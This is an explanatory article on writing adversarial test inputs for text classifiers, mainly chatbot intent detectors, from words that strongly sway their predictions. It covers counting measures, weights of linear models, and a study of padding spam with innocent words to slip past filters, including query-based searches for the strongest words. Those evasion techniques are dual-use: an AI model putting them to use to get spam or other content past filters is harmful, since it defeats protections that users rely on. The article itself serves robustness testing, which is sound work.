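# Building adversarial test inputs for text classifiers from the words that most influence their predictions

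## What is a keyword-built test input, and why might a classifier fall for it?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, called the label set. Spam filters are text classifiers, and so is the part of a chatbot that works out what a customer wants. These programs do well on texts that resemble their training examples, and often a few words per label account for much of that success. A tester can exploit this by finding words that seem to push the classifier strongly towards one label (keywords), using them to write a new text whose correct label is different, and checking which label the classifier assigns. The new text is a keyword-built test input, and the classifier being tested is the target classifier.

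### From words to a confidence score

The target classifier first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns the tokens into numbers, combines the numbers, and ends with one raw score, or logit, for each label. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, describe this last step for one family of neural networks: the network's final internal state, multiplied by a matrix with one row per label, gives the scores. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

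$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of label $i$, and the sum runs over all labels. Suppose three labels have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The highest of these, 0.67, usually serves as the classifier's confidence. Adding 2 to the first score alone raises the confidence to 0.94.

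So a modest increase in one score can raise confidence to nearly 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attributed many overconfident predictions to the fast-growing exponential, and found that a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. They also found that correct predictions tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, so confidence is useful for comparing inputs even when it is misleading for a single input.

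Softmax also makes the probabilities of the listed labels add up to one, and "none of these" is not a label unless a developer adds it. The classifier therefore divides all the probability among the listed labels, even when a text has nothing to do with any of them. If one word in such a text favours one label, there may be nothing in the text to favour another.

Chatbot builders deal with this by setting a confidence threshold. Google Cloud's *Intent matching* explains that in Dialogflow, Google's service for building chatbots, a label counts as a match only if its score reaches the threshold. Otherwise, the bot uses a fallback. *Default intents*, also from Google Cloud, gives a typical fallback reply: "I didn't get that. Can you say it again?" Google Cloud's reference pages list a default threshold of 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, for one version of the service. The right threshold depends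 on the number of labels, at least where the score is a softmax probability. With three labels, the highest probability is always at least one third, so a threshold of 0.3 would reject nothing. With 150 labels, the highest probability can fall below 0.01.

### Questions that belong to no label

The labels in a chatbot's classifier are called intents because each one names what the user wants, such as checking a balance or reporting a lost card. Users do not know the list of intents, so they eventually type an utterance (one question or command) that matches none of them. Such an utterance is called an out-of-scope input.

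*Generating Hard-Negative Out-of-Scope Data with ChatGPT for Intent Classification* (Li, Larson and Leach, 2024) gives an example of this problem in a personal finance bot. The classifier assigns "What is the balance in my bank?" the intent `balance` with confidence 0.99, and the bot reports $720.32. A question about tomorrow's weather also has `balance` as its best match, but with confidence of only 0.24, so the bot replies that it can answer only banking questions. "How do I balance on the river bank?" is assigned `balance` with confidence 0.94, and the bot again reports $720.32, although the user is asking about physical balance.

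Any threshold between 0.24 and 0.94 stops the weather question and lets the river question through. Stopping both would require a threshold above 0.94, which could also reject questions from genuine customers who phrase things less plainly than the first question does. The river question is a hard negative, which is an out-of-scope input that shares words or other features with the texts of a real label.

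Older evidence suggests that outside text is harder to spot when it is closer to the training texts. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a program to label each word's part of speech using the *Wall Street Journal*, then ran it on tweets and weblogs. They measured how often a word from the newspaper received higher confidence than a word from outside, where guessing would score 50%. The figure was 80% for tweets but only 61% for weblogs, whose style is nearer to newswire. The program's average confidence on weblog words was 93%.

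The classifiers of a few years ago often missed even out-of-scope questions that nobody had designed around keywords. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, tested BERT, a neural language model that Google released in 2018, on questions for a chatbot with 150 intents. BERT chose the right intent for about 96% of in-scope questions. It caught 52.3% of out-of-scope questions with a confidence threshold, and 40.3% with a 151st label for "out of scope", trained on 100 examples. Newer systems do much better on the same 1,000 out-of-scope test questions. The language-model classifier in *Agentic Clustering* (2026), which was given a written description of an out-of-scope category, put 891 of them in that category, along with 96 of 4,500 in-scope questions. This test did not measure how the classifier would handle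 questions written around its keywords.

### Why training rewards leaning on single words

A small invented dataset illustrates the mechanism, and later calculations also use it. A bank's chatbot has three intents, `balance`, `transfer` and `lost_card`, with ten training utterances each. The table gives the number of each intent's ten utterances that contain each word.

| Word | `balance` | `transfer` | `lost_card` |
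|---|---|---|---|
| "account" | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| "balance" | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| "money" | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| "card" | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| "lost" | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Training adjusts a classifier so as to lower a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. Take the simplest kind of classifier, where each word has one weight per label and a label's score is the sum of the weights of the words present. All weights start at zero, so each intent starts at a probability of 1/3. Every utterance that contains "balance" and carries the intent `balance` pulls the weight between the two upwards, by 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. Every utterance that contains the word under some other intent pulls the weight down by 1/3. Eight pulls up and one pull down come to

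$$8 \times \tfrac{2}{3} - 1 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 5.$$

"Account" appears in fourteen utterances and "balance" in nine, but half of the utterances containing "account" belong to other intents, so its total pull towards `balance` is only 7/3, or about 2.3. After the first step of training, "balance" has more than twice the weight of "account".

The training set in the table contains only banking questions, with no out-of-scope ones such as a question about balancing on a river bank. Only one utterance, labelled `transfer`, counts against treating the word "balance" as proof of the intent `balance`. Once that word has brought the training utterances close to probability 1, the pulls shrink towards zero, so further training teaches the classifier little about what the rest of the sentence contributes.

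Similarly, a classifier can get most questions in real intent data right from their words alone. Larson and colleagues also tested a linear classifier that sees which words a question contains but not their order. It reached 91.0% accuracy on the 150 intents, compared with 96.9% for BERT under the same conditions.

Part of the reason lies in how people produce training data. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, model the process for a task with two labels. Start from a world in which a word such as "amazing" appears equally often in positive and negative reviews. Whoever collects the data throws out a fraction $r$ of the negative reviews that contain the word and draws again. Among the reviews with "amazing" that remain, the share of positive ones is

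$$p = \frac{1}{2 - r},$$

which is 0.5 when $r$ is 0, two thirds when $r$ is 0.5, and 1 when $r$ is 1. Collecting more data in the same way does not bring the share back to 0.5; it only makes the skew easier to detect. For longer label sets, *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) gives the corresponding ideal, in which each of N labels has probability 1/N whatever single word is present. In the toy dataset that would be 1/3. For "balance" and the intent `balance` it is 8/9.

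Gardner and colleagues then gave trained models single-word inputs to check whether they had picked up the skew. Their main test used a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly associated with it in the data and the 50 least associated. The model gave the label a higher probability for the first group, by 14.7, 7.9 and 12.5 percentage points on the three labels. On a second dataset, about a hundred times smaller, the gap was only 2.2 points. They concede that one-word inputs are odd for such a model, and a word may influence the prediction less inside a sentence.

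A classifier doesn't necessarily rely on a skew in the data. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, found ten surface patterns that went with particular labels in a sentence-pair dataset, edited the patterns out of texts while keeping the meaning, and measured whether the label's probability fell. It fell for nine of the ten with BERT and for six with RoBERTa, a closely related model. For sentiment words in film reviews, it fell for none of the 13 they could test. This last result offers only limited reassurance about intent keywords, which, like sentiment words, are part of what the label means. Removing "balance" from a sentence that still asks for a balance tests whether the word is necessary for the prediction. A keyword-built test input tests whether the word is sufficient for the prediction when the rest of the sentence means something else, so a classifier that passes the first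 test can still fail the second.

Shared words don't explain every mistake, either. In *Are Pretrained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* (2021), a classifier confused certain pairs of intents, and it still confused most of them after the words they had in common were blanked out. It still assigned one utterance to the intent `bill_balance` with confidence 0.84 when only "my water" and a blank were left.

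### Altering an old text or writing a new one

Most adversarial testing of text classifiers starts with an existing text and makes small changes to it, such as typing errors, synonyms or rephrased passages. These changes preserve the meaning, so the correct label stays the same, and the classifier fails if its answer changes. For example, "What is the blance in my bank?" is still a question about a balance. Spammers did something similar early on by padding their messages with innocent words. In 2004, the programmer John Graham-Cumming showed that one machine-learning filter could learn which words to add to a spam email to get it past another.

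Keyword-built inputs do the reverse. They keep the keywords but change the meaning, so the classifier fails if its answer stays the same. Li and colleagues make the same distinction. They count their questions as a kind of adversarial example, but write them from scratch instead of perturbing existing text. Because a new text has no label to inherit, someone has to determine the correct one.

Every method of this kind therefore has three steps. The tester chooses words that seem to push the target classifier towards one label, puts one or more of them in a text meant to have a different correct label, and then checks that the text's correct label is in fact different. Li and colleagues, for instance, pair frequent words, have ChatGPT write questions using the pairs, and check the labels with ChatGPT and then by hand.

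The label check is easy to underrate. "How do I see my balance on the bank's app?" contains both words of the river-bank question but belongs to `balance`, so a classifier that predicts `balance` is correct. People also write questions that don't fit the intended label. When Larson and colleagues asked crowd workers for out-of-scope questions, only about 69% of the questions they wrote were out of scope. Some mistakes remain in the finished data. *Agentic Clustering* points to "give me the weather forecast for today", which is labeled out-of-scope in a dataset with a weather intent.

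### The five intent datasets

Five public datasets of chatbot utterances recur in this work, and their label sets differ greatly in size. CLINC150, by Larson and colleagues, has 150 intents in 10 domains such as banking, travel and cooking. It contains 22,500 in-scope questions and 1,200 out-of-scope ones.

Banking77 contains 13,083 customer questions about banking, labelled with 77 intents. Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders*, deliberately made the intents fine-grained, so a single word is often not enough to identify one. For example, "Could you assist me in finding my lost card?" and "I found my lost card. Am I still able to use it?" belong to different intents. The difficulty varies by intent, and *RuleChef* (2026) describes `exchange_rate` as easy to detect from keywords and `beneficiary_not_allowed` as harder.

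HWU64 has 25,716 utterances covering 64 intents in 21 domains. Liu, Eshghi and colleagues gathered the utterances for *Benchmarking Natural Language Understanding Services for building Conversational Agents* (2019) by asking crowd workers how they would talk to a home robot.

ATIS is a collection of spoken questions about air travel from the early 1990s. Published counts of its intents differ. *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition* (2024) lists 26, while *Multi-Layer Ensembling Techniques for Multilingual Intent Classification* (2018) counts 17 single intents and 8 combinations of intents. About 70% of the utterances fall under one intent, `flight`.

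Snips has seven intents of roughly equal size, drawn from areas such as weather, restaurants and entertainment. Its utterances average about nine words, according to *A survey of joint intent detection and slot-filling models* (2021). *Main Predicate and Their Arguments as Explanation Signals For Intent Classification* (2025) marks an average of 3.4 words per utterance as explaining the intent, so two well-chosen keywords can make up more than half of the evidence for a label.

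## How are keywords chosen by counting words?

Counting words takes fewer resources than other ways of finding keywords. It requires labelled texts, ideally the target classifier's own training data, but no access to the classifier.

### The basic recipe

The tester first lemmatises the texts, replacing each word with its dictionary form so that "card" and "cards" count as the same word. Next, the tester uses a ready-made list to delete stop words, which are very common words such as "the", "my" and "of", and also deletes tokens of one or two letters, many of which are fragments of contractions like "I've". These steps reduce "I've lost both of my cards" to "lose" and "card". For each label, the tester then counts how many of its texts contain each remaining word and keeps the n words with the highest counts.

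The tester uses lemmas only to count words. The target classifier receives "lost", not the lemma "lose", so the tester has to switch back to the forms customers type before writing test inputs. The toy dataset from the previous section keeps "lost" as it is.

One can count either the texts that contain a word or the word's total occurrences, as *Frequency-based feature selection* (2008) explains. The choice hardly matters for chatbot questions of about nine words. In long documents, counting total occurrences can rank a name higher because a single text repeats it forty times.

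Stop lists can remove useful words. In *Fightin' Words*, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) looked for the words that separated Democrats from Republicans in US Senate speeches on abortion. They pointed out that a stop list would delete "her", which plainly matters in that debate. Chatbots have the same problem, since most stop lists include "not", which is part of the name of the Banking77 intent `beneficiary_not_allowed`.

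On the toy dataset, with n set to 2, the recipe gives "balance" (8 utterances) and "account" (7) for `balance`, "money" (7) and "account" (6) for `transfer`, and "card" (9) and "lost" (6) for `lost_card`. "Account" is on two lists because it is common across banking questions, so a test input built on it would probably be weak. The textbook page on frequency-based selection describes the same problem in news stories, where the days of the week are frequent under every topic and don't help distinguish one topic from another.

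### Comparing a label with the rest

The remedy is to compare a word's frequency under one label with its frequency elsewhere. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) does this with a ratio:

$$\text{PMI}(w, c) = \log_2 \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

Here $p(w, c)$ is the share of all texts that contain word $w$ and have label $c$, $p(w)$ is the share that contain the word, and $p(c)$ is the share that have the label. If the word and the label are unrelated, the ratio is 1 and the PMI is 0. For "balance" and the intent `balance`, the ratio is

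$$\frac{8/30}{(9/30)(10/30)} \approx 2.67,$$

and its base-2 logarithm is about 1.42. "Account" gets only 0.58 for `balance` and 0.36 for `transfer`, well behind "money", which gets 1.07 for `transfer`.

For `lost_card`, "lost" has a PMI of 1.58 and "card" has 1.30. If one customer wrote "I lost my card yesterday" and "yesterday" appears nowhere else in the data, its PMI for `lost_card` is also 1.58. With three labels of equal size, this is the highest possible value, and every word that occurs under only one label reaches it, whether it occurs six times or once. Many words in real vocabularies occur only once or twice, and these fill the top of a PMI ranking. In *A Comparative Study on Feature Selection in Text Categorization*, Yang and Pedersen (1997) attributed PMI's poor results in choosing a classifier's vocabulary to this bias towards rare words and to its sensitivity to errors in the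 estimated probabilities.

A classifier can also learn from such accidents. *Feature selection*, from the same 2008 textbook as the page on frequency, gives the example of a hypothetical training set in which "arachnocentric" happens to occur only in documents about China, so a classifier wrongly files later documents containing the word under China. But a single example usually moves a weight only slightly. In the first training step of the simple classifier from the previous section, "yesterday" gets a pull of 2/3 towards `lost_card`, while "lost" gets 4 and "card" gets 5.33.

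A minimum count removes the rarest words, and smoothing lowers the scores of those that remain. The tester smooths by adding a constant to each word's count under each label. In the toy dataset, adding 1 to each count while keeping each intent's share at one third lowers the score of "lost" to 1.22 and that of "yesterday" to 0.58. Adding 10 puts "card" (0.48) ahead of "lost" (0.42), so heavy smoothing also favours frequent words.

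The right constant depends on dataset size. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) added 100 when ranking words in collections of hundreds of thousands of sentence pairs. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021), which covers a clinical dataset, added 50 and excluded tokens that occurred fewer than five times. Either constant would remove nearly all the differences in an intent dataset with 100 examples per label.

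A minimum count removes the rarest words, but the rarest of the remaining words still have an advantage. Monroe and colleagues discuss a published list of the baby names most typical of highly educated parents, which included only names that appeared at least 10 times. They suspect that the names at the top appeared 10 times or barely more.

### Chi-square and smoothed log-odds

Chi-square takes the amount of evidence into account. Let A be the number of texts with both the word and the label, B the number with the word but another label, C the number with the label but not the word, and D the number with neither. For N texts in total,

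$$X^2 = \frac{N(AD - BC)^2}{(A+C)(B+D)(A+B)(C+D)}.$$

The result measures how far the four counts are from what they would be if the word and the label were unrelated. *χ2 Feature selection* gives an example with about 800,000 documents, of which 49 contain "export" and belong to the topic poultry. About 6.6 such documents would be expected by chance, and $X^2$ is about 284.

For the word "balance" and the intent `balance`, A, B, C and D are 8, 1, 2 and 19, so $X^2$ is 17.9. "Yesterday" gets only 2.1 for `lost_card` because it appears in a single utterance, which is little evidence. Squaring removes the sign, so a word can also score highly because it is rare in an intent. "Account" gets 8.1 for `lost_card`, more than the 3.3 it gets for `balance`, because it is unusually rare in questions about lost cards. A tester looking for words that push towards a label should therefore keep only those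 that occur with it more often than chance predicts.

When chi-square is used as a significance test, the usual cut-off for a one-in-a-thousand chance of error is 10.83. Some words will score above it by luck, because a vocabulary involves thousands of tests. *Assessing χ2 as a feature selection method* (2008) considers this harmless as long as the scores are used only to rank words.

Yang and Pedersen found that chi-square scores correlate strongly with the number of documents containing a word, but they were choosing a vocabulary for training a classifier. The textbook page on frequency-based selection notes that plain frequency often does well when one keeps many thousands of words. A tester who keeps five words per label has much less room for common words like "account" that don't help distinguish the labels, so chi-square may still be worth computing.

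Monroe and colleagues recommend a measure that combines smoothing with an estimate of uncertainty. Let $y$ be the number of times the word occurs under the label and $n$ the total number of words under that label, with $y'$ and $n'$ the same quantities for the other labels together. The smoothing comes from a prior, an imaginary sample of $\alpha_0$ words in which the word occurs $\alpha$ times. The log-odds difference is

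$$\delta = \ln\frac{y + \alpha}{n + \alpha_0 - y - \alpha} - \ln\frac{y' + \alpha}{n' + \alpha_0 - y' - \alpha},$$

and dividing it by its approximate standard error gives a z-score:

$$z = \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{y + \alpha} + \dfrac{1}{y' + \alpha}}}.$$

The Senate speeches show why both parts matter. When Monroe and colleagues ranked words by the difference in their share of each party's speech, "to" was among the top Democratic words and "the" among the top Republican ones. Ranking by log-odds with only slight smoothing favored odd words such as "Chinese" and "bankruptcy". Z-scores gave lists that made sense, with words about women and their right to choose for Democrats and about babies and medical procedures for Republicans, but a few function words remained. Basing the prior on how often senators used each word across all topics replaced most of those with words such as "infant"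 and "brutal".

In the toy dataset, suppose every utterance has eight words, all different, and set $\alpha_0$ to 24, divided among the words in proportion to their overall frequency. Then "yesterday" has a log-odds difference of 2.98 for `lost_card`, close to the 3.03 for "lost". Dividing each difference by its standard error separates them, giving z-scores of 0.9 for "yesterday" and 2.2 for "lost".

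The next table compares the measures. Its last column shows the pull on each word's weight in the simple classifier's first training step.

| Word and intent | Count | PMI | Chi-square | Log-odds z-score | First-step pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "card", `lost_card` | 9 | 1.30 | 18.4 | 2.8 | 5.33 |
| "balance", `balance` | 8 | 1.42 | 17.9 | 2.7 | 5.00 |
| "lost", `lost_card` | 6 | 1.58 | 15.0 | 2.2 | 4.00 |
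| "money", `transfer` | 7 | 1.07 | 9.1 | 2.2 | 3.67 |
| "account", `balance` | 7 | 0.58 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 2.33 |
| "account", `transfer` | 6 | 0.36 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.33 |
| "yesterday", `lost_card` | 1 | 1.58 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.67 |

Chi-square and the z-score rank the words in the same order as the pull does, except in the last two rows. Raw counts rank "account" too high, and PMI ranks "yesterday" equal to "lost". Seven rows of invented data are weak evidence about real classifiers, but they suggest using chi-square or smoothed log-odds when the label has only a few dozen examples.

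### How many words it took to fool a spam filter

An experiment with spam filters shows how much the choice of counting method can matter. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek took the position of a spammer who pads a message with innocent words. The padding doesn't change the message's correct label, but the spammer, like the tester, has to find the words that move the classifier most strongly towards one label.

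Lowd and Meek trained two filters on the same 500,000 Hotmail messages, which volunteers had marked as spam or legitimate. Each filter adds up one weight for each word in a message and compares the total with a threshold. A naive Bayes filter sets a word's weight directly from the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. A maximum entropy filter, or logistic regression, adjusts all the weights together to predict the labels as well as possible. For each way of choosing words, they estimated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

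| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | Makes spam easier to catch | Makes spam easier to catch |
| Common words in Reuters news | 1,350 | 1,420 |
| Common words in written English | 1,920 | 2,110 |
| Common words in spoken English | 1,470 | 1,040 |
| Common words in USENET posts | 898 | 845 |
| High frequency ratio, Reuters news | 112 | 735 |
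| High frequency ratio, written English | 133 | 305 |
| High frequency ratio, spoken English | 159 | 256 |
| High frequency ratio, USENET posts | 257 | 149 |
| Queries to the filter, first words found | 59 | 20 |
| Queries to the filter, strongest words | 29 | 9 |

Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because spammers already used so many of them that an arbitrary dictionary word was more typical of spam than of real mail. Common words worked, but it took so many that the message would be absurdly long. Some of the estimated word counts exceed the number of words on the list used, because Lowd and Meek extrapolated from the typical weight of a word on that list.

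The frequency ratio is a word's frequency in ordinary English divided by its frequency in a public archive of spam. Ordinary English stood in for legitimate mail, which spammers could not easily get. With every source of English and both filters, choosing words by this ratio instead of plain frequency reduced the number of words needed by a factor of between about 2 and 14. This is the best evidence here for comparing word frequencies in one label with those in the rest, although the common-word lists came from general English and would have been better if the spammer could have counted words in legitimate email.

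The last two rows required access to the filter. Lowd and Meek started with one spam message and one legitimate message, and changed one word at a time until they had a message that the filter barely classified as spam. They then added each dictionary word to it in turn. A word was good if adding it changed the verdict to legitimate. This took a few thousand queries. To find the strongest good words, they also looked for words typical of spam and added those to the message. If a good word still changed the verdict after they had added a spammy word, it had the larger weight of the two. This took more than 60,000 queries, but reduced the number of words needed to 9 for the maximum entropy filter. With enough queries, one can also recover a linear filter's weights.

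That filter was more accurate than naive Bayes on ordinary messages, but it also put more weight on individual words. With both set to block 10% of legitimate mail, it let through 31% less spam. Its most innocent word supplied 63% of the weight needed to get a typical blocked message through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes.

Keyword lists also go out of date. At first, padding spam with words from the query-based lists cut the amount the filters blocked by between 63% and almost 100%. After Lowd and Meek retrained the filters with 5,000 additional messages, including padded spam, both blocked about as much as they had before the attack. A tester should therefore recount the words whenever the target classifier's training data changes.

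Other experiments from the period gave mixed results. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reviewed them, including a 2004 test by Wittel and Wu. In that test, adding 50 common English words got spam past one filter, SpamBayes, but not past another, CRM-114. Critics objected that the test messages had almost none of the header information on which such filters rely. Modern neural classifiers process words in context rather than just adding up fixed weights, so we should not expect the figures of 9 or 112 words to apply to a current chatbot.

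### Separating meaning from coincidence

A word can score highly for a label because of its meaning, as with "basketball" and sport, or because of where the data came from. The score alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so Guo, Han and Huang (2021) use two filters to separate them in *What Have Been Learned & What Should Be Learned?*.

The first filter is statistical. It gives each word a weighted log-likelihood ratio for a label,

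$$\text{wllr}(w, c) = p(w \mid c)\,\log\frac{p(w \mid c)}{p(w \mid \bar{c})},$$

where $p(w \mid c)$ is the word's frequency in texts with the label and $p(w \mid \bar{c})$ its frequency in all other texts. Multiplying by $p(w \mid c)$ holds back rare words. In the toy dataset, with base-2 logarithms, "balance" scores 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.05) = 3.2 for its intent, while "account" scores 0.7. A word that never occurs under another label would score infinity, so this measure needs smoothing too.

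The second filter compares the word's meaning with that of the label's name. It represents each as a word vector, a list of numbers learned from large amounts of text so that words with similar uses have similar vectors. It measures similarity as the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

Words that pass both filters are class-indicating words. Words that pass only the statistical filter are fake class-indicating words, and the rest are class-irrelevant. Guo and colleagues call all three types "role keywords", although for a tester only words that pass the statistical filter are keywords in the usual sense. They checked 100 news texts by hand and found that 89% of the words extracted as class-indicating were correct when each filter kept the top 10% of a text's words, compared with 75% when each kept the top 30%.

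One example of a fake class-indicating word comes from a BERT-based classifier that sorts Chinese news into four classes. The classifier was 98.92% accurate on its test set, yet inserting the word "team" into a sentence about education changed its prediction to sport. Many of the sport texts came from academic reports, so the classifier also associated phrases such as "based on this article" with sport. An otherwise accurate classifier can therefore fail in this way, but a handful of sentences is too few to establish how common the failure is.

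Some indirect evidence on a larger scale suggests that fake class-indicating words mislead classifiers. If they do, adding training texts with those words deleted should improve accuracy more than adding texts with random words deleted. It did, but only slightly. Averaged over four news datasets, the advantage was 1.4 percentage points with 500 training texts, 0.2 with 1,000 and 1.2 with 2,000.

A year later, Guo, Han and Huang (2022), in *Selective Text Augmentation with Word Roles for Low-Resource Text Classification*, split the words into four groups by also separating out those that resemble the label in meaning but rarely occur with it. For a newsgroup about electronics, "transistor" and "circuit" passed both the statistical filter and the one for meaning. The names "Caruth" and "Oliver" passed only the statistical filter, as did "sufficient" and "signature". The sample had 100 documents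 from 20 newsgroups, about five each, so the names of a few frequent posters could easily end up on the list.

Test inputs are easier to write for fake class-indicating words than for genuine ones. A question can mention a team or a signature and still be about almost anything, so the writer can easily put such a word in a text with a different correct label. This is harder with "balance", because most banking questions that contain it do ask for a balance. The writer has to use another sense of the word, as in the question about balancing on a river bank. Checking the label therefore matters more, but the question is also closer to what a real customer might type than one built around an unrelated surname.

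### What counts leave out

All of these measures describe the labelled data, but two classifiers can learn different things from the same data. Lowd and Meek trained their naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters on the same messages. The list of high-ratio words from Reuters was the best counted list for naive Bayes, requiring 112 words, but the worst of the ratio lists for maximum entropy, requiring 735. The USENET list had the opposite result. Naive Bayes computes its weights from almost the same ratio that Lowd and Meek used to rank the words, so a good match is unsurprising. Maximum entropy may give a word little weight if other words in the same messages already indicate the same class.

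Counts are still informative, since words associated with a label in the data raised that label's probability in single-word tests by Gardner and colleagues. But the effect was far larger on one dataset than on the other, and a tester could not predict its size from the counts alone.

A classifier can also keep relying on a word after word counts no longer show a strong association between it and a label. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) describes an experiment that reweighted a dataset to remove most of the associations between single words and labels. Models trained on the reweighted data were still biased. One possible reason is that the associations between labels and pairs of neighbouring words had become stronger, which a count of single words cannot detect. The experiment used short texts, so the result may not hold for longer ones, though chatbot questions are also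 short.

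## How are keywords read from a linear model's weights?

Counting methods score each word separately, but a linear classifier learns the weights of all words together, so a word gets a smaller weight if the words around it already predict the label. The target classifier is usually not linear, so the tester trains a simple linear classifier on the same data as a stand-in and reads the keywords from its weights.

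### From weights to a score

A linear classifier's score for label $c$ is

$$s_c(x) = w_c \cdot x + b_c$$

Here $x$ lists one feature value for each word in the vocabulary. In the simplest version, this value is the number of times the word occurs in the text. The list $w_c$ holds one weight per word for label $c$, and the bias $b_c$ is a starting score that does not depend on the text. A word's contribution to the score is its weight times its feature value, so absent words contribute nothing.

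Suppose that, for the intent `balance`, the word "balance" has a weight of 2.0, "account" has 0.5, the bias is −1, and all other words have weights of zero. "What is the balance of my account?" scores 2.0 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. "How do I balance on the river bank?" scores 1.0, which is still positive. The word "river" can't lower the score, because it never occurred in the training data and so has no weight.

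Testers commonly train such models one-vs-rest, with a separate yes-or-no classifier for each label. For label $c$, let $y_i$ be +1 if training text $i$ has the label and −1 if it has any other. A linear support vector machine (SVM) chooses the weights and bias that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w_c \rVert^2 + C \sum_i \max\big(0,\; 1 - y_i\, s_c(x_i)\big)$$

The first term, the regularisation, penalises large weights. The second adds a loss for every text whose score is not on the correct side of zero by at least 1, and the constant $C$ sets how much those losses matter relative to the penalty. Logistic regression has the same structure but replaces the maximum with $\ln(1 + e^{-y_i s_c(x_i)})$, which never reaches zero. After training, the tester keeps the words with the largest positive weights for each label.

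ELI5, a Python library, prints these sorted lists. It needs the trained classifier and the component that turns words into features. Without that component, it prints feature numbers instead of words. ELI5's *Debugging scikit-learn text classification pipeline* applies the library to a logistic regression that sorts posts from four newsgroups. The classifier gave high weights to names and pieces of email addresses. The top three words for the atheism group were "mathew" (1.99), "keith" (1.93) and "atheism" (1.83), and for the medical group, "pitt" (2.02) ranked above "doctor" (1.95).

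Removing headers and footers from the posts reduced accuracy from 89.1% to 85.2%. The tutorial describes the lower figure as a fairer measure of performance on new messages. The first list is still useful for testing a classifier trained on the uncleaned posts. For example, a tester could easily write a post about medicine that mentions someone called Keith.

### Why raw weights mislead

Words that occur together share their weight. Suppose "routing" and "number" always appear together in the training data and must contribute a total of 2 to the classifier's score. If each has a weight of 1, the penalty on squared weights is 1² + 1² = 2, but if one of them has the whole 2, the penalty is 4. Regularisation therefore splits the weight evenly, and a word like "digits" with a weight of 1.5 ranks above both, although the pair contributes more. A test input that contains only "routing" gets half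 of the pair's contribution.

The lasso, another kind of regularisation, penalises the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares. The penalty is then 2 however the weight is split, and the lasso often keeps one word and drops the other. scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* shows the problem with wage data in which age and years of experience rise together. Across 25 refits on different parts of the data, with almost no regularisation, whenever one of the two coefficients was positive, the other was negative. Stronger regularisation made both positive but smaller, while the lasso dropped one of them. The guide recommends such refits as a check on stability, and a tester can use them to keep only the words that stay near the top.

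Regularisation strength also changes the ranking. The next table uses the toy dataset and the intent `lost_card`. To keep the arithmetic simple, each word has its own logistic regression with no bias.

| Word | Utterances in `lost_card` | Utterances in other intents | Weight, strong regularisation ($C$ = 0.05) | Weight, weak regularisation ($C$ = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "card" | 9 | 2 | 0.15 | 1.42 |
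| "lost" | 6 | 0 | 0.14 | 2.96 |
| "yesterday" | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 1.63 |

Strong regularisation favours frequent words, much as raw counts do. Weak regularisation shares PMI's weakness of favouring words that occur under only one label, even if they occur only once, so a minimum count is useful here too.

TF-IDF is a common feature scaling that gives rarer words larger values. scikit-learn's default version multiplies a word's count by $\ln\frac{1+N}{1+n} + 1$, where $N$ is the number of texts and $n$ is the number that contain the word. In the toy dataset, the multiplier is 1.95 for "card" and 2.49 for "lost". If "card" has a weight of 1.2 and "lost" has a weight of 1.0, "card" ranks first by weight but contributes less when each word appears once (2.34 versus 2.49). scikit-learn then scales each text's features to a standard length, so the same word usually contributes less in a longer text.

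The remedy is to rank words by their weight times their typical value when present. ELI5's *scikit-learn* page describes a `coef_scale` option that multiplies the weights before display. The scikit-learn guide suggests multiplying by a feature's standard deviation instead, but a word's standard deviation depends on how often it occurs in the dataset. A tester who will insert the word anyway doesn't need to adjust for that frequency.

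A different problem arises when one softmax model handles all the labels. Suppose "balance" has weights of 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0 for `balance`, `transfer` and `lost_card`. Adding 3 to each gives 5.0, 3.5 and 2.0. Every text containing "balance" once now scores 3 higher on all three labels, and softmax cancels the increase:

$$\frac{e^{z_i + 3}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + 3}} = \frac{e^3 e^{z_i}}{e^3 \sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

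The predictions are identical, but "balance" now looks like a keyword for `lost_card`. Adding the same list of numbers to every label's weights never changes the predictions, but it can change which words look like keywords. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) checked this numerically with 10 labels and 1,000 inputs, combining such shifts with other changes that should also cancel out. The largest difference in any probability was about 3 in 100 trillion. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows that a shift of this kind in an image classifier badly distorted explanations computed from the raw scores, without changing the classifier's output.

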